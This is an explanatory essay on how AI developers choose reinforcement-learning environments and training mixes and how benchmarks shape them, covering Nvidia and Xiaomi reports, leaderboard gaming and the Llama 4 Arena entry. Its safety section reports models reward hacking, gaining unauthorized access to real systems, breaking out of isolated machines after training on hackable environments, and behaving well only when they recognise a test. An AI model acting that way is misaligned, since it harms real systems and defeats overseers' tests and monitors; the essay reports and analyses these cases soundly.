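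Groups with identical rewards drop out, and some kinds of task lose far more groups than others. To keep the proportions fixed, Xiaomi divides the number of groups it wants from each source by the share it expects to keep. If it wants 100 groups from a source and expects to keep a tenth, it starts 1,000. The time per attempt also differed by a factor of 66 across 25 data sources. Without a correction, the batch would fill up with tasks that finished quickly and gave mixed results.

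The number of tasks in a domain is a poor guide to its share of the training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists environments with about 350,000 tasks in total. About 135,000 are questions in science and related subjects, and 121,000 are mathematics problems. The two environments for using workplace and banking tools together have about 1,700 tasks, less than 0.5% of the total. But Nvidia kept a fixed ratio of domains in each batch, so it could give tool use a much larger share by repeating those tasks more often.

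Labs can also train on different domains separately or together. Nvidia found that training on all its environments together brought steady gains, while training on a single environment often lowered scores on other benchmarks in ways that later training couldn't reverse. It again saw severe regressions from single-environment training with the larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Nvidia trained that model on 21 environments at once, but gave full software engineering tasks their own stage because those attempts take much longer and would have held up the rest.

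Later Nvidia models combine joint and separate training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage covering tasks from office work to safety. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also starts with joint training, but then builds specialised teacher models from the resulting model. Xiaomi trained its main model on a mixture and then had it learn from teachers for different domains, including some where automatic grading is difficult.

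Training on one dataset at a time makes it easier to see what each contributes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) tested five Surge AI datasets by training a separate small set of added parameters for each on the same Nvidia model. The dataset of complex instructions contained only single requests, but training on it raised the score on a benchmark of longer conversations by 8.3 points. The tool-use dataset changed the model's behavior on an office-automation benchmark, where the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

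Training on one domain can affect performance in others, which makes it hard to set each domain's share of the mix by its label. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model, found that RL on coding also improved performance on other kinds of tasks. A lab that gives coding 68% of its training may therefore owe some of its progress in tool use to coding.

Each environment's share of the training mix can also change during training. *RISED* (2026) describes a method that generates attempts at 128 tasks from three environments at each step, then selects 64 of those tasks to train on. The selection determines how much each environment contributes, but the method has to generate attempts that the model never learns from. The experiments used models with only three or four billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how well the method would work at a large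 lab.

### Choosing a mix by its benchmark scores

A lab can also try out several mixes and keep the one that gives the best results. In mathematical terms, it chooses the shares w to maximize

J(w) = v<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub>(w) + v<sub>2</sub>S<sub>2</sub>(w) + … + v<sub>n</sub>S<sub>n</sub>(w)

- w is the list of shares w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each group of environments. None can be negative, and they add up to 1.
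- S<sub>j</sub>(w) is the score on benchmark j of a model trained on the mix w, and n is the number of benchmarks.
- v<sub>j</sub> is the importance that the lab gives to benchmark j.
- J(w) is the weighted total that the lab is trying to make as large as possible.

Nobody knows S<sub>j</sub>(w) until they have trained a model on that mix. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models, so trying ten mixes at full scale would have cost $26 million. Developers can test mixes on smaller models or in shorter runs instead, but the mix that works best there may not be the best for the final run.

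The benchmarks affect the result through the values of v. If no benchmark measures an ability, improving it adds nothing to J, so the search will favour practising it only if that also raises another score. *LegoEnv* gives a small example of what can go wrong. Every request in its training data called for an action, so nothing rewarded the model for recognising that it should do nothing. After supervised training on this data, two weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of whether a model can tell that none of its tools are relevant. The researchers noticed the drop because they had included this test in their evaluation.

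Under the formula, the training mix depends on which tests a lab includes and how much weight it gives each. The tests don't have to be public benchmarks. A lab could give most of the weight to private tests based on its customers' work.

Open developers have documented this procedure more clearly for earlier stages of training than for RL. Olmo 3's developers used it to choose their pretraining mix, as described earlier. For the supervised stage of Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia set the amount of each dataset by estimating how much the model needed to perform best on that dataset's task alone. This method uses scores to set amounts, but it ignores the datasets' effects on one another. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Super* and *MiMo-V2.6* all describe how their RL mixes were organised but don't explain how the developers chose the proportions.

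Benchmarks affected one important decision about RL at Nvidia, which said it trained on all environments together because scores on other benchmarks were falling. Xiaomi tracked four benchmarks during training, and its larger model's score on one of them, the coding benchmark DeepSWE, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi doesn't report changing the training mix to raise any of these scores.

### What open developers disclose

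The three most detailed accounts differ in what they count and how they divide the training.

| Report | Environments | Filters | Shares | Scores followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Nine, with about 350,000 tasks | Removes tasks solved on every attempt | Fixed ratio of domains, with rising difficulty | A broad set of benchmarks |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 21, using 37 datasets | Removes tasks solved consistently | Joint training, then a separate stage for software engineering | A similar broad set |
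| *MiMo-V2.6* | Thousands for professional work, plus coding, design and cybersecurity | Audits graders, and drops groups that all pass or all fail | 68% coding, 32% everything else | DeepSWE, AutomationBench and in-house tests of visual coding and cybersecurity |

Other developers give much larger numbers. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) lists about 20 general-domain tasks for Alibaba's Qwen3, 20,000 parallel environments for Qwen3-Coder, and hundreds of thousands of environments for MiniMax M2.5. These can't be compared directly, since 20,000 environments running in parallel might include many copies of the same one. The guide also quotes the Qwen team, which attributed most of Qwen3.5's improvement after pretraining to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The team said it aimed for difficulty and breadth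 rather than high scores on narrow benchmarks, but the number of environments can't confirm this account of its motives.

This is only indirect evidence about closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The filtering probably applies to them, because a group of identical rewards gives no signal to any lab that compares attempts in this way, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees worked at frontier labs. The shares are harder to infer, because closed labs have more money, exclusive contracts with suppliers and far more information about what their customers do. They may care less about public benchmarks than a company that needs good scores to get its open model noticed, or they may care just as much because their releases attract more attention. Open developers also choose what to publish, and even a detailed report on a mix can leave out the alternatives the team rejected.

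### Excluding environments for safety

A lab can also give an environment no weight because of what it might teach the model, even if training on it would raise every score. The best evidence of this from a closed lab is Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), which describes several interventions during the year.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did include one. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments.

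By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking and running them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration, and returned them to the mix only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

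In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In response, it paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a monitor to detect attempts to escape from an environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most RL had resumed. According to Anthropic's post, some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review, and others needed an updated monitor. The company did not say when they would return.

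OpenAI made similar decisions in August. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's statement that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold then, while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other workloads would remain paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies had named their RL environments as a source of the problem.

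Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its isolated machine and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. But Anthropic deliberately chose only hackable environments, whereas a production mix also contains many sound ones. The experiment shows that hackable environments can teach dangerous behaviour, but not how many of them a mix can contain before the behaviour appears.

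## How benchmarks enter the choice of environments

Labs rarely leave an environment out of the training mix for safety reasons. More often, they decide based on how it will affect the model's abilities, which they can estimate quickly with benchmarks. Benchmarks can also influence earlier decisions about which tasks to order and how to design them, and the later decision about which trained model to release. Closed labs reveal little about these decisions, so most of the evidence comes from open developers, suppliers and public leaderboards.

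### Karpathy's argument

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy wrote of his "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks" and explained why. If a program can check some kind of work automatically, a developer can train a model on it with RL for a long time, and the model becomes much better at that work and at closely related work. Most benchmarks also rely on an automatic check, because scoring would otherwise be slow and expensive, so a benchmark is "almost by construction" an environment in which a model could train. A developer can apply RL to tasks of the same kind. The developer can also generate synthetic training data, which Karpathy considers a weaker form of the same approach.

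Some software uses the same format for testing and training. Developers can use an environment built with Prime Intellect's Verifiers library to train a model, test it or generate synthetic data. If the date bug were in this format, a developer could turn it from a test into a training task by sending the score to the training algorithm instead of a results table.

Karpathy believes lab teams use this opportunity to build environments "adjacent to little pockets of the embedding space occupied by benchmarks". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. He means that the training tasks resemble the test items, so the model improves much more on tasks like these than on others. He calls this uneven ability "jagged" intelligence.

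Karpathy used the industry slang *benchmaxxing*, which means choosing training data, environments or model versions to raise benchmark scores, whether or not the model improves at anything else. A developer can benchmaxx even without benchmark-adjacent training, by picking the version of a model that happens to suit a test. Karpathy wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form", but the practice he described doesn't require the actual test items.

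The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. If a test can score a model automatically, a developer can build similar tasks that reward the model automatically. The second half is a claim about what teams do, and Karpathy gave no example of a lab or benchmark. His word "inevitably" is also too strong, because a lab that could build such tasks might choose not to.

Benchmarks without an automatic check can also become training targets. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two answers. A developer can train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward, though this is less reliable than running a test suite. Karpathy included winning Arena votes among the things that models are optimised for.

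According to Karpathy, most of the progress in ability during 2025 came from longer RL runs, which used computing power that labs had intended for pretraining. If he is right, the same bias in the choice of environments would have mattered more at the end of that year than at the beginning.

### Ordering tasks to raise a score

Benchmarks influence the choice of environments most directly when a model gets a disappointing score. Suppose a team preparing a release runs its model on SWE-bench Verified, sorts the failures by type and finds that the model often mishandles dates and time zones. The team orders 500 tasks that involve them from a supplier, trains the model on those tasks and runs the benchmark again. The benchmark determined what the team bought, even though none of its items entered the training data. Whoever is responsible for the release or for that ability decides what to order,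 and the supplier may never learn which score prompted the order.

The evidence that labs do this is mostly testimony. Sutskever and Karpathy described it in general terms, and Mercor's chief executive said his firm sometimes prices tasks according to what a leaderboard position is worth to the customer. None of them connected a particular order to a particular released model.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors for xAI had instructions to raise the rank of its Grok model on WebDev Arena. This comes from a news report rather than a disclosure by xAI, and the instructions don't establish whether the contractors' work went into RL environments or other training data.

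The design of WebDev Arena suggests what such work might involve. A user asks for a website, two anonymous models each build one, and the user votes for the better result (Epoch AI, *Text Arena (Coding)*). Willison (2024) pointed out in *WebDev Arena* that in practice it tests React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web pages. A team that wanted a higher rank would have good reason to practise with those tools rather than others. It would also have good reason to make pages that look good on first viewing, and less reason to make the code easy to maintain, because voters mainly compare the finished pages, which the site displays side by side.

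The leaderboard converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. On the scale that such leaderboards conventionally use, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) of 29 December, the second-placed model had a rating of 1480 and the fourth-placed model 1471. By this formula, the higher-rated model would win about 51% of contests between them. A slight improvement in how pages look could therefore move a model up two places. The top nine models that day came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai, with none from xAI. That isn't good evidence about whether the reported effort worked, because rivals had released new models in the meantime.

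A lab that wants to build better websites for its customers might hire people to write web tasks, and its orders could look much the same as those of a lab that wants a higher leaderboard rank. But only the lab working for customers would still pay for training in accessibility or security if the leaderboard's voters never noticed the results.

### Using a benchmark as a template

A benchmark can also influence the design of training tasks when nobody is trying to raise its score. The engineer or supplier who builds a coding environment may choose to reuse a benchmark's format, including its type of prompt, tools and grading method, because it has working software and is familiar to buyers.

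When describing the simpler coding environments to Barber and Denain, one founder used SWE-bench Verified's labels, FAIL_TO_PASS for tests that a repair must fix and PASS_TO_PASS for tests it must not break. Suppliers had evidently adopted the benchmark's terms. It is harder to tell how much of their environments' design came from the benchmark, since any programmer who wanted to check a repair automatically might sort the tests into the same two groups.

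The same founder said that coding environments were moving beyond this format towards the way software engineers work, with a code editor, GitHub and Linear, a program for tracking assignments. Barber and Denain also found that benchmarks typically give a model one request, while interest was growing in environments where the model and user exchange several messages. In both cases, suppliers were building things that the familiar benchmarks didn't measure. A benchmark's format can be a useful template at first and then lose its influence as customers ask for more realistic environments.

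Prime Intellect offers the clearest public record of benchmarks entering a collection of environments. The company, which also trains open models, launched its environments hub in August 2025 with bounties for particular tasks, and called the selection "intentional". It wrote in *Environments Hub* (2025) that it wanted to build towards a leading open model, INTELLECT-3, for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own.

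Two months later, the hub had gained more than 400 environments and evals. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) announced hundreds of thousands of dollars in further grants and listed "popular evaluation suites" first among its examples of what contributors might build. The program offered beginners $100 to $500 for a simple task and approved applicants $1,000 to more than $5,000 for a complex one. Approved applicants who rebuilt an established benchmark had to show that their version reproduced the known scores of several models.

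This last rule makes sense for measurement, because a copy that gives different scores is useless for comparing models. The rule also gives anyone who wants to train on the benchmark a faithful copy of its conditions. The hub's early contents included AIME-25, a set of math competition problems, and terminal-bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Hugging Face's guide *Exploring Environments Hub* lists both as evaluation environments.

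Prime Intellect said in October that it had already been "training and evaluating INTELLECT-3" on environments and evals from the community. It didn't specify there which it had used for training and which for evaluation, so the announcement isn't evidence that the model trained on benchmark items. The same programme paid for both environments and evals in the same format, and it was up to the developer to keep them apart. Prime Intellect also offered to cover academics' evaluation costs if they built new benchmarks with its library and released them on the hub, which would make the benchmarks ready for use in RL as soon as they were published.

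The company had reasons for the programme besides its own scores. It argued that start-ups were selling environments exclusively to a few large labs, and that open models would fall further behind unless researchers could share environments. The programme used existing benchmarks as a convenient starting point, but the company also asked for environments in areas that common benchmarks cover poorly, such as code quality, creative writing and realistic conversations in which the instructions change.

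### Generating variants of public items

A developer that wants more tasks than a benchmark contains can have a language model write variations on the published items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so 100 variants of each would give 50,000 tasks. The team responsible for training data makes this decision, and it needs neither a large budget nor an outside supplier.

Suppose the date bug were one of those items. The model might write a new task in which a different function miscounts the days between dates on either side of 29 February. It might add a similar bug to a calendar program in another language. Or it might leave the code alone and reword the bug report. The developer could then run the tests on each variant and discard any variants that don't work.

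The first two variants would be benchmark-adjacent tasks, because the model would have to find and repair a fault it hadn't seen. The third would be contamination, because the code and the correct repair are unchanged. Some variants fall between these and are hard to classify, such as one that changes only the function names.

Much therefore depends on which benchmark items the developer starts from. The Olmo 3 team generated its practice problems from the training set of MATH and disclosed this publicly. Applying the same procedure to the test set would have produced near-copies of the questions used for scoring. A description of the finished dataset might not reveal which set the developer had used, because either would yield a large number of synthetic math problems.

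The Olmo example comes from midtraining rather than RL. Sutskever spoke of generated variations only in general terms, and Karpathy mentioned synthetic data without giving an example. Developers have also generated puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning.

### Firms that sell both tests and training

Building benchmarks takes much the same skills as building training tasks, so the same firms often make both. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for RL environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Another interviewee thought the best people for building tasks were probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". A lab that hires such people benefits from their sense of what makes a task difficult and fair. It may also get tasks that closely resemble their benchmarks, even if they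 never reuse an item.

Scale AI is a prominent example because it both sells training data and publishes leaderboards that rank models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of evaluation by private data curators, uses Scale as its example of a privately curated leaderboard, where the organisation that ranks the models hides some or all of the evaluation process. Keeping test items secret prevents developers from training on them. But if the firm that holds the items also sells training tasks, outsiders can't check how similar those tasks are to the test items.

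Ownership adds another conflict of interest. In June 2025, Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of a deal that gave it 49% of the company, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Three months later, Scale launched a public ranking called SEAL Showdown. It uses votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, who receive free access to leading models instead of payment, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Meta therefore owned nearly half of the firm compiling a ranking that would be expected to include its own models. This doesn't mean that Scale favoured Meta, but readers had to take the ranking's fairness partly on trust.

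LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, has a different business but a similar conflict of interest. It doesn't depend on paid graders, because about five million people a month compare models on its site for free. The research firm Sacra estimates in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* (Asplund) that LMArena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in 2025. LMArena earns this money by selling rankings and analytics to the labs whose models it ranks. A lab would presumably buy the analytics to learn what users like and where its models lose, which would help it both improve its product and rise on the leaderboard.

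A vendor may use the same staff, rubrics and idea of a good task for both its benchmark and its training tasks. Customers who buy the training tasks then get practice suited to the benchmark, even if neither side planned this and the vendor passed on no test items.

### Keeping the version that scores best

Benchmarks also have an influence after training, when a lab compares several mixes or several *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The team in charge of the release considers the benchmark score when deciding which version to keep. This decision can also affect later environments. If the chosen version trained on more web design than the others, the team may give web design a larger share next time, in line with the formula for choosing a mix.

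Most of this selection is hidden, but some of it has become visible on Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data from several sources, covering two million contests and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site allowed a few favoured developers to test many variants privately and publish the result for only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before the release of Llama 4.

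Testing many variants can raise the best score even if none of them is better than the rest. Each rating contains some random error because it depends on which users happened to vote. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 6 points, a plausible size given the margins LMArena publishes. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 12 points too high on average.

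LMArena replied that it designed its policy to prevent this. In the statement that Willison quotes, it says it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases publicly. If that score comes from new votes, most of the luck disappears. But variants also differ in ways that voters consistently notice, such as the length and friendliness of their answers, and those advantages will last. Willison was disappointed with the reply because he thought that letting companies submit dozens of models and withdraw all but the best encouraged them to game the system and hid useful information about the failures.

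Singh and colleagues also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the same source. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on data from a benchmark's own users can evidently raise scores on a related test a great deal, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain would appear in other uses. It also concerns training data in general rather than RL environments.

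Access to such data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, because their models took part in so many contests. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8%, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. The lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything, including code and data. Singh and colleagues estimated another 29.7% for models whose developers release only the trained parameters, for a total of 38.5%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also rejected a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, saying that the figures behind it were unrelated to Chatbot Arena.

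Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests. Their interest is a reason to examine the disputed estimates carefully, but LMArena didn't deny in its policy statement that private testing took place.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

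Llama 4 is the best-known example of a company entering a special version of its model on a leaderboard. When Meta released the model family in April 2025, an experimental version of one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labelled the entry as experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. They soon noticed that the public version didn't give the long, lively, emoji-filled answers that had done so well in the voting.

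LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests for the public to inspect. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It then added the ordinary version to the leaderboard. AI News reports that older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked above it. LMArena also changed its rules, and by September 2025 it was stating that the leaderboard would include only generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

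Meta replied that it often tries out many variants of a model, and it described the experimental one as "optimized for conversationality". This reasonably explains why the version existed, since a company might well develop a chattier model for consumers. It doesn't explain why Meta publicised that version's rank while releasing a different version to customers.

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account several months later. In a Financial Times interview, reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was senior and had long experience at the company, but he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after a public disagreement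 over strategy. His remarks are better evidence of what people at Meta came to believe than of who made each decision.

According to Particle.news, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, had earlier attributed others' difficulty in replicating Meta's results to differences between the cloud services running the model. This could explain uneven results from the same public model, but not the difference between two versions that Meta had trained to behave differently.

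The affair concerns the choice of model variants more than the choice of environments. None of these accounts describes the RL tasks behind Llama 4, and Meta could have produced the experimental version by changing only how it trained the model on human preferences. The affair is relevant because it shows how much a single public ranking mattered to a leading developer, and that getting caught can have serious consequences. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

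### How this can happen without deception

People often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without cheating, through a series of decisions that are each easy to defend. A team may use public benchmarks to track progress because they are ready to use and allow comparison with rivals. It then investigates the items its model fails, buys tasks that address those failures, and keeps the tasks that help.

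A made-up example shows how such decisions can add up. Suppose a lab considers 100 candidate environments, 20 of which resemble the benchmarks it tracks, and keeps an environment only if a trial run raises its average benchmark score. If 80% of the similar environments and 30% of the others pass, the lab keeps 16 similar ones and 24 others, which doubles the similar share from 20% to 40%. If the lab then asks its suppliers for another 100 environments in those new proportions and runs the same trial, it keeps 32 similar ones and 18 others. Environments that resemble benchmarks now make up 64% of those kept in the second round, although the lab never made resemblance a criterion.

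The size of the effect depends on numbers that outsiders don't have. If improvement carried over easily between different kinds of work, the pass rates for the two groups would be closer and the mix would change more slowly. A lab that relied mostly on private tests based on its customers' work would drift towards those instead, which might be what it wants. The process is the same either way, because an environment that improves something the lab doesn't measure looks like a waste of money.

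Deliberately targeting a benchmark is also different from deceiving readers about it. The Olmo 3 team deliberately generated problems to raise a MATH score, and it told its readers so. LMArena complained that Meta hadn't been clear enough about which Llama 4 model it had entered, and the complaint would have been weaker if Meta had announced prominently that the entry was a special version. A lab may also report every score honestly and still give its readers a false impression, because it doesn't know how much its purchases have favoured the tests.

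### Alignment tests as targets

Developers also test whether models behave well when they have an opportunity to lie, cheat or evade control. These alignment tests usually have a scenario, tools and a grader, like coding environments, so a lab could turn them into training tasks or write new tasks that resemble them. The lab would have a good motive, since it wants the model to behave well in these situations.

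A model can earn a high score on an alignment test either by learning to behave well in general or by learning to recognise the signs of a test and behave well when it sees them. Training that closely resembles the test rewards both equally. Mythos Preview wrote notes to a non-existent reviewer, which shows that models pick up incidental features of their training environments. Those environments weren't alignment tests, but a model that has learned to expect a reviewer might behave differently when it concludes that nobody is checking.

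An inflated score is more serious on a test of a model's behaviour than on a coding benchmark. A customer will probably notice and complain if a model does well on SWE-bench but badly on their code. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer may not find out until the model does harm in use.

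## Why practice near a benchmark can raise the score more than the ability

A lab that keeps whatever training raises its benchmark scores will get higher scores. Whether its customers also get a better model depends on *transfer*, which is improvement on tasks unlike those in training. An example with invented numbers shows how much transfer can matter.

Suppose a lab can run ten units of RL and has two kinds of environment to choose from. One unit of benchmark-adjacent training, on tasks like the date bug in the format of SWE-bench Verified, adds 3 points to the benchmark score and 0.5 points to the model's performance in real work. One unit of broad training, on many kinds of software work, adds 1 point to each. Ten units of benchmark-adjacent training therefore add 30 points on the benchmark and 5 in real work, a score inflation of 25 points, while ten units of broad training add 10 points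 to each. A team that compares the two models by benchmark score will release the one with benchmark-adjacent training, although the other would have given customers twice the improvement.

The example assumes that the tenth unit helps as much as the first. In reality, returns diminish and a benchmark has a maximum score, so a lab that has already practised heavily near a benchmark might gain more points from broad training. The example also assumes that only a sixth of the benchmark gain from benchmark-adjacent training carries over to real work, and this assumption matters more.

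If each unit of benchmark-adjacent training added 1.5 points to real work instead of 0.5, ten units would add 30 points to the benchmark score and 15 to real work, and the team would be right to choose it. The score gain would still overstate the gain in real work by 15 points, which would mislead anyone comparing the model with a rival trained broadly, but customers would get the better model. Choosing by score harms real work only when benchmark-adjacent training raises the score more than broad training does but improves real work less.

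The lab could also test its models on real work and include the result in the weighted total it uses to choose a mix. Suppose real work has weight v and the benchmark has weight 1 − v. In the original example, a unit of benchmark-adjacent training then adds 3(1 − v) + 0.5v, or 3 − 2.5v, to the total, while a unit of broad training adds 1. Broad training adds more only if v is greater than 0.8, so a benchmark whose score rises a lot with practice can still determine the mix even if the lab also measures real work.

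### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first posted their paper on this problem in July 2024, more than a year before Sutskever and Karpathy's remarks. They wanted to know whether newer models were better than older ones or had merely practised more on the kinds of task in the tests. They tested 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but not the later stages, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.

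They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then begin to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to pretraining data. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computing power used in its pretraining.
- c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the accuracy of random guessing, and α is how fast it rises after that.
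- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models that used the same computing power.
- ε is random noise.

The newer models had an advantage of about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice and tested it again. For MMLU the practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

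The researchers also recreated the advantage on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then got the full practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models were better at MMLU's multiple-choice format and hadn't simply memorised test items. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant advantage when tested this way, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format.

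Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably does make a model better at school mathematics. But the 19-point lead on GSM8K was poor evidence that newer models had learned more from their pretraining in general. The mathematics training was supervised, so these results don't show how large the effect would be with RL.

### The cost on other tests

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 study from Apple, measured what happens to other abilities when developers select training data for particular benchmarks. The study concerns web text for pretraining, not RL environments. But unlike in most RL studies, the researchers tested each model on both a large group of benchmarks they had targeted and another large group they hadn't.

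The researchers converted benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into embeddings, then ranked the documents by their similarity to each question. They trained a small classifier to recognise documents in the top tenth and used it to filter a much larger collection. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training text was either similar to ten standard benchmarks, similar to 39 others, or selected by a widely used general filter.

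| Text used for training | Average score on ten standard benchmarks | Average score on 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the general filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similar to the ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points compared with the general filter, but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. In the invented example, benchmark-adjacent training still helped real work, though only half as much as broad training did. Here, the model trained on targeted data did worse on untargeted tasks than the one trained on generally filtered data, because keeping one document meant discarding another.

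Training on text chosen for a narrower target lowers scores on other tests more. In shorter training runs, the model trained on text similar to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had the highest HellaSwag score, 61.5%, but scored only 28.7% on MMLU and 15.6% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A model trained on text similar to all ten benchmarks scored less than two points lower on HellaSwag, at 59.9%, and more than 20 points higher on each of the other two, at 48.9% on MMLU and 40.4% on TriviaQA.

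The number of targets mattered too. The researchers added the 39 benchmarks to the target set in random order and tracked scores on the ten held-out benchmarks. Those scores stagnated as the number of targets went from one to five, then rose reliably as it increased further. If RL works the same way, a lab could get a broadly capable model by taking its environments from dozens of unrelated benchmarks, but not by following only three or four.

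The gains depended on the material's similarity to the benchmark, and access to the exact test questions added almost nothing. Models averaged 62.4% when the researchers selected text by its similarity to the test questions, and 62.3% when they used each benchmark's separate training questions instead.

### New questions from the same source

Something similar happens in RL. Developers usually test for generalization by training on some of a benchmark's questions and keeping the rest for the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much this separation shows. They trained two versions of each model with GRPO, one on a benchmark's training questions and the other directly on its test questions, and compared their scores on the test. They defined the gap between them as

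gap = (T − U) / T

where T is the test score of the model that trained on the test questions, and U is the score of the model for which those questions were unseen.

The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before RL and 74.0% after RL on either the training questions or the test questions. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, its score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after RL on the training questions and to 75.6% after RL on the test questions. Across both models and four benchmarks, the scores from the two kinds of training never differed by more than about 1%.

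Chen and colleagues concluded that a good score on unseen questions is no longer enough to show that a model generalizes. If training on the test questions gives no advantage, they must be very similar to the training questions, at least in the ways that matter to RL. A good score then shows that the model can handle more questions from the same source, but not whether it can handle questions from a different one.

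In the HeadQA result, a tenth of the training questions produced about 90% of the gain. The models are unlikely to have learned enough medicine to explain that gain from a small sample of exam questions without explanations. They more likely learned to apply their existing knowledge to questions of this kind.

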